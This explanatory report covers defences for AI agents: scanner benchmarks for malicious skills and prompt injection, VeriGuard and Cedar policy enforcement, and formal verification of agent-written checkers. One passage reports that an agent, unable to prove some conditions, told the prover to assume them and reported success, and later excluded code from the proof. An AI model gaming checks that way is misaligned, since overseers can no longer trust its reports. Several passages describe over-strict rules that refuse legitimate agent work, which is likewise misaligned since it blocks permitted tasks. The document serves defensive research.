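Scanners need far less human time, but their accuracy varies widely. *MalSkillBench*, from June 2026, tests them on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. A language model wrote 3,214 of the malicious skills, covering 108 combinations of attack method, harmful behaviour and placement in the skill. A coding agent ran each of these in an isolated container. The benchmark kept a generated skill only if system logs or a second model confirmed the attack, or if the agent recognised and refused an injected instruction. Two researchers checked 300 generated skills and agreed with every label.

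The table shows results for six of the 12 scanner configurations.

| Scanner | Malicious skills detected | Benign skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, fixed rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Scanners that use a language model find more attacks because they can compare what a skill does with what it is supposed to do. They also raise more false alarms, since many legitimate skills install software or ask for credentials. AI-Infra-Guard detected 99.2% of attacks in code but only 74.8% of those in written instructions. According to the abstract, the best scanner also "collapses" on prompt injection, but in the detailed results Sentry detected 97.6% of those attacks.

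The choice of test set can reverse the ranking of scanners. VirusTotal detected 87.9% of the 703 malicious skills collected from real registries, while AI-Infra-Guard detected only 74.0%. VirusTotal's rate was high because most of the skills came from a few malware campaigns that it recognised.

False alarms matter most in a large registry where attacks are rare. Suppose 0.16% of 100,000 skills are malicious, the rate Liu and colleagues confirmed. At its benchmark rates, Sentry would flag about 157 of the 160 malicious skills and roughly 23,400 benign ones, so only one flag in 150 would be correct. In a library of 20 checkers, the same false-alarm rate would mean about five unnecessary reviews, which a team could easily handle.

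None of the 15 harmful behaviours in the benchmark is a checker that allows an action it should forbid, so these detection rates do not measure how well scanners find missing conditions. A scanner is still useful for finding code that does not belong in a checker, such as a command that contacts an outside server.

### How VeriGuard writes and proves a policy

A proof can cover inputs that no tester would think to try. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe a system that turns a user's security request into a Python function and tries to prove that the function meets a set of conditions. The request might be that an agent must not email anyone outside the company. VeriGuard works in four steps:

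1. A language model writes the policy function, which returns True or False with a reason. In a separate call, a model writes the conditions that the function must meet.
2. A validator looks for ambiguities and asks the user to resolve them. If no user is available, a model chooses the most plausible meaning.
3. A model writes ordinary tests, and the system revises the function until it passes them or reaches the limit on attempts.
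4. A program verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the function meets the conditions. If it fails, its error report goes back to the model, which revises the function or the conditions.

Programmers write the statement to be proved as a Hoare triple:

{*P*} *f* {*Q*}

If the precondition *P* holds when the function *f* starts, the postcondition *Q* must hold when it finishes. In the email example, *P* could be that the function receives a complete list of recipients. *Q* could be that it returns True only if every address on the list belongs to the company.

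Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard with four models on Agent Security Bench, which includes prompt injection and poisoned memory. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 50% to 64% of the time on average, depending on the model. No attacks succeeded with VeriGuard, or with a simpler guard that asked a language model whether each action broke the policy. But agents completed more of their legitimate tasks with VeriGuard. With Claude Sonnet 4, they completed 85.1%, compared with 68.3% under the simpler guard.

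When the team added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success had already fallen to zero before the proof step, so these results don't show that the proof itself improved security. Task success depended heavily on how VeriGuard responded to a violation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 38.1% of tasks when VeriGuard blocked the whole action, and 63.3% when it stopped only the suspicious tool call and prompted the agent for a new plan.

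VeriGuard made no errors on a test of access to hospital databases. On a web-browsing test with GPT-4o, it caught 99.0% of forbidden actions, but 8.7% of its refusals were wrong.

The proof doesn't cover two steps that depend on a language model. A model writes the conditions, so Miculicich and colleagues say users must check them by hand. When the agent runs, a model also reads the agent's text and fills in the function's arguments. If the model leaves an outside address off the list of recipients, the proved function will approve the email.

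### Policies in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for writing access rules, and its restricted design makes those rules easier to analyse. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (June 2026), Mondl, Maisel and Brock used a language model to translate an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and written policies into Cedar.

Cedar's tools check each draft for syntax errors, fields that the agent's tools don't have, and rules that conflict or have no effect. A second model judges whether the rules match the original text. The first model revises the draft in response to both. A separate engine then applies the finished rules to each tool call, so a prompt injection can't cause it to skip a rule. If the engine fails, the harness blocks the action.

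Mondl and colleagues tested the method on an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of the rules by hand. The automatic translation covered more, though Mondl and colleagues do not say how many. They then replayed recorded runs through the Cedar rules, which blocked every hostile run in which the agent tried to change a record, but also 94% to 100% of the ordinary runs in which it tried to do so.

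Many of these refusals may have been correct. The two rules that applied most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before a change, and the original benchmark had no such policy. But a rule that refused every change would have scored just as well. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy their rules enforced, not whether agents could still do their work under it. They all work for Sondera, which released the harness.

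They warn, based on their field testing, that overly strict rules can lead developers to disable protections entirely. They give no figures, but the warning supports the concern that false refusals can eventually become a security problem.

### Proving what a skill cannot do

Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, tries to prove that a skill uses only the capabilities it declares, such as reading certain files or contacting certain sites. The method, published in May 2026, has three layers:

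- A static analyser reads the skill's scripts without running them and lists every effect they could have. All of these must be on the declared list.
- The harness accepts a tool call from the agent only if the call's capability is on the same list.
- A solver searches for any sequence of calls, up to a fixed length, that could change something without a matching approved entry in the log.

The skill includes the evidence in a signed bundle. When the harness loads the skill, it repeats all three checks instead of relying on whoever produced the bundle. If a check fails, the harness lowers the skill's trust level and can request human approval more often.

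In Metere's worked example, a skill downloads web pages and summarises them. The method's first layer found that the skill's script also wrote to a temporary folder, which the skill had not declared. Metere does not measure how often the method would catch such undeclared effects.

The released code is also weaker than the theory. The theorem for the first layer assumes an analyser that never misses a possible effect, but the code searches for known patterns. For the third layer, the worked example uses a solver to cover sequences of 100 calls, while the code tries every sequence. With three declared capabilities and one symbol for everything else, there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, sequences of that length, so the code could only check much shorter sequences. Its 53 passing unit tests do not remove either limit.

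This kind of proof suits checkers well because most of them need few capabilities. It could show that a checker never opens a network connection or writes to a file, but not that its answers are right, since a checker that approves everything also stays within its declared capabilities.

### A correct proof of the wrong rule

Suppose an agent writes a checker for a company that deletes old files after 30 days, unless a lawyer has placed them on hold:

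```python
def may_delete(age_days, on_hold):
    return age_days > 30 and not on_hold
```

The precondition is that `age_days` is zero or more. The postcondition is that the function returns True exactly when the file is more than 30 days old and not on hold. A prover can easily confirm this for every input.

A clinic then reuses the function but has to keep patient records for ten years, or about 3,650 days. The proof is still valid because neither the code nor the specification has changed. The table compares the answers for four records.

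| Record | Company's rule | Clinic's rule | Function's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days old | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 400 days old | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
| 4,000 days old | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 4,000 days old, on hold | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

All four of the company's tests pass when the clinic runs them, but the 400-day record exposes the error once the clinic supplies its own expected answers. The constraint gives a false permit for every record between 31 and 3,650 days old that is not on hold.

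A better design would replace the number 30 with a parameter, `keep_days`. A prover could then show that the function follows the rule for any retention period, and the proof would remain useful at the clinic. Each deployment would have to supply its own value, with no default to inherit by accident. The proof would still not cover the meaning of the inputs. If the clinic's database gave ages in hours, the function would allow deletion after about five months.

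*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a similar error in a collection of security software that agents wrote and verified, with 49,280 machine-checked proof obligations. One component encoded messages for FrodoKEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. It always used two bits per coefficient, which is right for the smallest version of FrodoKEM but wrong for the larger ones. The prover had shown that the code had no run-time errors, and the tests for the smallest version passed. Only official test cases for the larger versions revealed the mistake.

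Agents can also weaken the proof. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove some conditions, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. After a person noticed, Philipp banned this use of assumptions, but the agent later excluded many pieces of code from the proof instead. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) also warns that agents can produce convincing evidence for incorrect software, and recommends protecting the specifications. A reviewer of a proved checker should therefore read the specification and its list of assumptions before the code.

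### Adopting a checker in a new deployment

The clinic's error shows why a team should repeat acceptance tests in each new deployment, using expected answers from people who know that deployment's rules. The tests should include both forbidden and legitimate actions, because a checker that refuses everything or allows everything could pass a test with only one kind.

The tests should run through copies of the real tools, because an error may lie in how the harness passes information to the checker. If the checker blocks all 300 of a set of independent forbidden actions, the 3/*n* rule puts the false-permit rate for actions of that kind below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Cases just inside and just outside each limit are especially useful because random examples may never include them.

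Limiting a checker's privileges reduces the damage if the tests miss something. Besides blocking network access and file writes, a team can run the checker in a separate process with no credentials and a time limit. The harness should refuse the action if the checker crashes or times out. This favours security over availability, so an attacker who can crash the checker can also stop legitimate work.

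In a staged release, the new checker first runs beside the existing limits and only records what it would have decided. The team examines the disagreements, then lets the checker control a small share of the work before using it everywhere. This should reveal false refusals quickly, but the team should also test forbidden actions during the trial to expose false permits. It should also confirm which version each server is running, which Knight Capital failed to do.

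An expiry date forces a team to reconsider a checker even if nobody has noticed a change. A new model, tool or set of permissions should trigger the same review immediately. Expiry must not simply switch the checker off, since that would leave the action unguarded. The harness could keep the old checker running and also require human approval until the new tests pass.

The table shows how much of this advice rests on tests with agent-written code.

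| Practice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Retesting in the new setting | Tested on agent-written code: it exposed Philipp's encoder error, and Shah and Kathrotia used it on a stop check |
| Few privileges | Carried over from security engineering; Atinafu and Cohen tested a related protection for scoring code |
| Staged release | Carried over from ordinary software releases |
| Expiry dates | Carried over from digital certificates and software approvals |
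| Withdrawal of derived code | Proposed for agent-written code; Wu and colleagues showed that deleting only the original can fail |

### Withdrawing everything derived from a bad source

When a team finds a bad checker, example or training record, the team has to find everything that agents derived from it. Provenance records let the team trace these artifacts generation by generation, but some copies will have no record. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) proposes combining provenance records with clone detection, which searches for similar code even after developers have changed it. It also proposes a public reporting system, like the one for ordinary software vulnerabilities, that would link flaws to model versions and types of prompt. The paper reports no test results for either proposal. Clone detection may work poorly when the flaw is a missing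 condition, because the correct and faulty versions of a checker can be almost identical.

A complete search can also flag too much code. Suppose an agent reads two earlier checkers before writing each new one. Over five generations, a checker can have as many as 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 ancestors, and a flaw in any of them makes it suspect. But an agent that reads a flawed checker may not copy the flaw. The team should therefore test all the flawed checker's descendants for the known flaw and withdraw those that fail. If the source was malicious and the flaw is unknown, suspending all the descendants is safer.

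Withdrawing a constraint is harder than deleting an ordinary tool. If the harness removes a payment checker and continues without it, agents can make any payment. The harness should instead block payments or send them to a person until a replacement is ready. Restoring an older version is safe only if it passes the current tests.

Enyedi cites measurements showing that attackers continued to exploit Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a widely used logging library, for years after its disclosure in 2021. Faulty checkers that agents have copied into their harnesses could also remain in use long after their flaws are disclosed.

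### Reusing a checker or writing a new one

Writing a new checker for each deployment avoids inheriting an old one's flaws, and language models have greatly reduced the work this takes. Philipp spent about six hours supervising the agents that wrote FrodoKEM, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable program. He estimates the overall saving at 20 to 40 times but calls the comparison illustrative because it rests on one case. The remaining human work is mainly deciding what the code should do and checking that the specification matches that decision.

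Whether reuse saves time depends on how much of that work a team must repeat. Let *g* be the cost of writing a checker, *v* the cost of a full review, and *a* the cost of checking an existing one's assumptions in a new deployment. If both approaches need the same tests, the costs for *n* deployments are:

reuse: *g* + *v* + *na*

new checkers: *n*(*g* + *v*)

In an invented example, writing a checker takes one hour, fully reviewing it takes five, and checking its assumptions takes an hour and a half per deployment. For ten deployments, reusing one checker takes 21 hours, while writing and reviewing a new one each time takes 60. Reuse saves time as long as checking the assumptions takes less than 5.4 hours per deployment. A team that skips this check will save more time but lose the protection it provides.

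Reusing one checker across deployments also concentrates the risk in a single large failure. Suppose any checker has a 2% chance of a serious flaw and a company has 50 deployments. If they all share one checker, there is a 2% chance that all 50 are affected. If each has its own checker and the flaws are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one is affected. The expected number of affected deployments is one in both cases. A shared checker is also a more attractive target for an attacker.

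However, review and use over time can make the shared checker less likely to be flawed, and one correction can protect every deployment. New checkers also may not be fully independent. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* notes that a flaw learned by a model may recur across projects with similar requests. A new checker can also inherit a flaw if its author reads old examples from the library.

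A team can keep much of what it has learned without keeping the code. It could save the specification, the reasons behind each limit and the forbidden actions found in past incidents, then have a model write a new checker for each deployment. People would still have to update the specification and the expected answers, or the new code would reproduce the old assumptions. This makes most sense for short rules such as the clinic's, where a full review takes little time. For more complicated code, such as a parser or a guard that restores damaged files, past corrections are harder to reproduce, so it is usually better to reuse a reviewed version and retest it.
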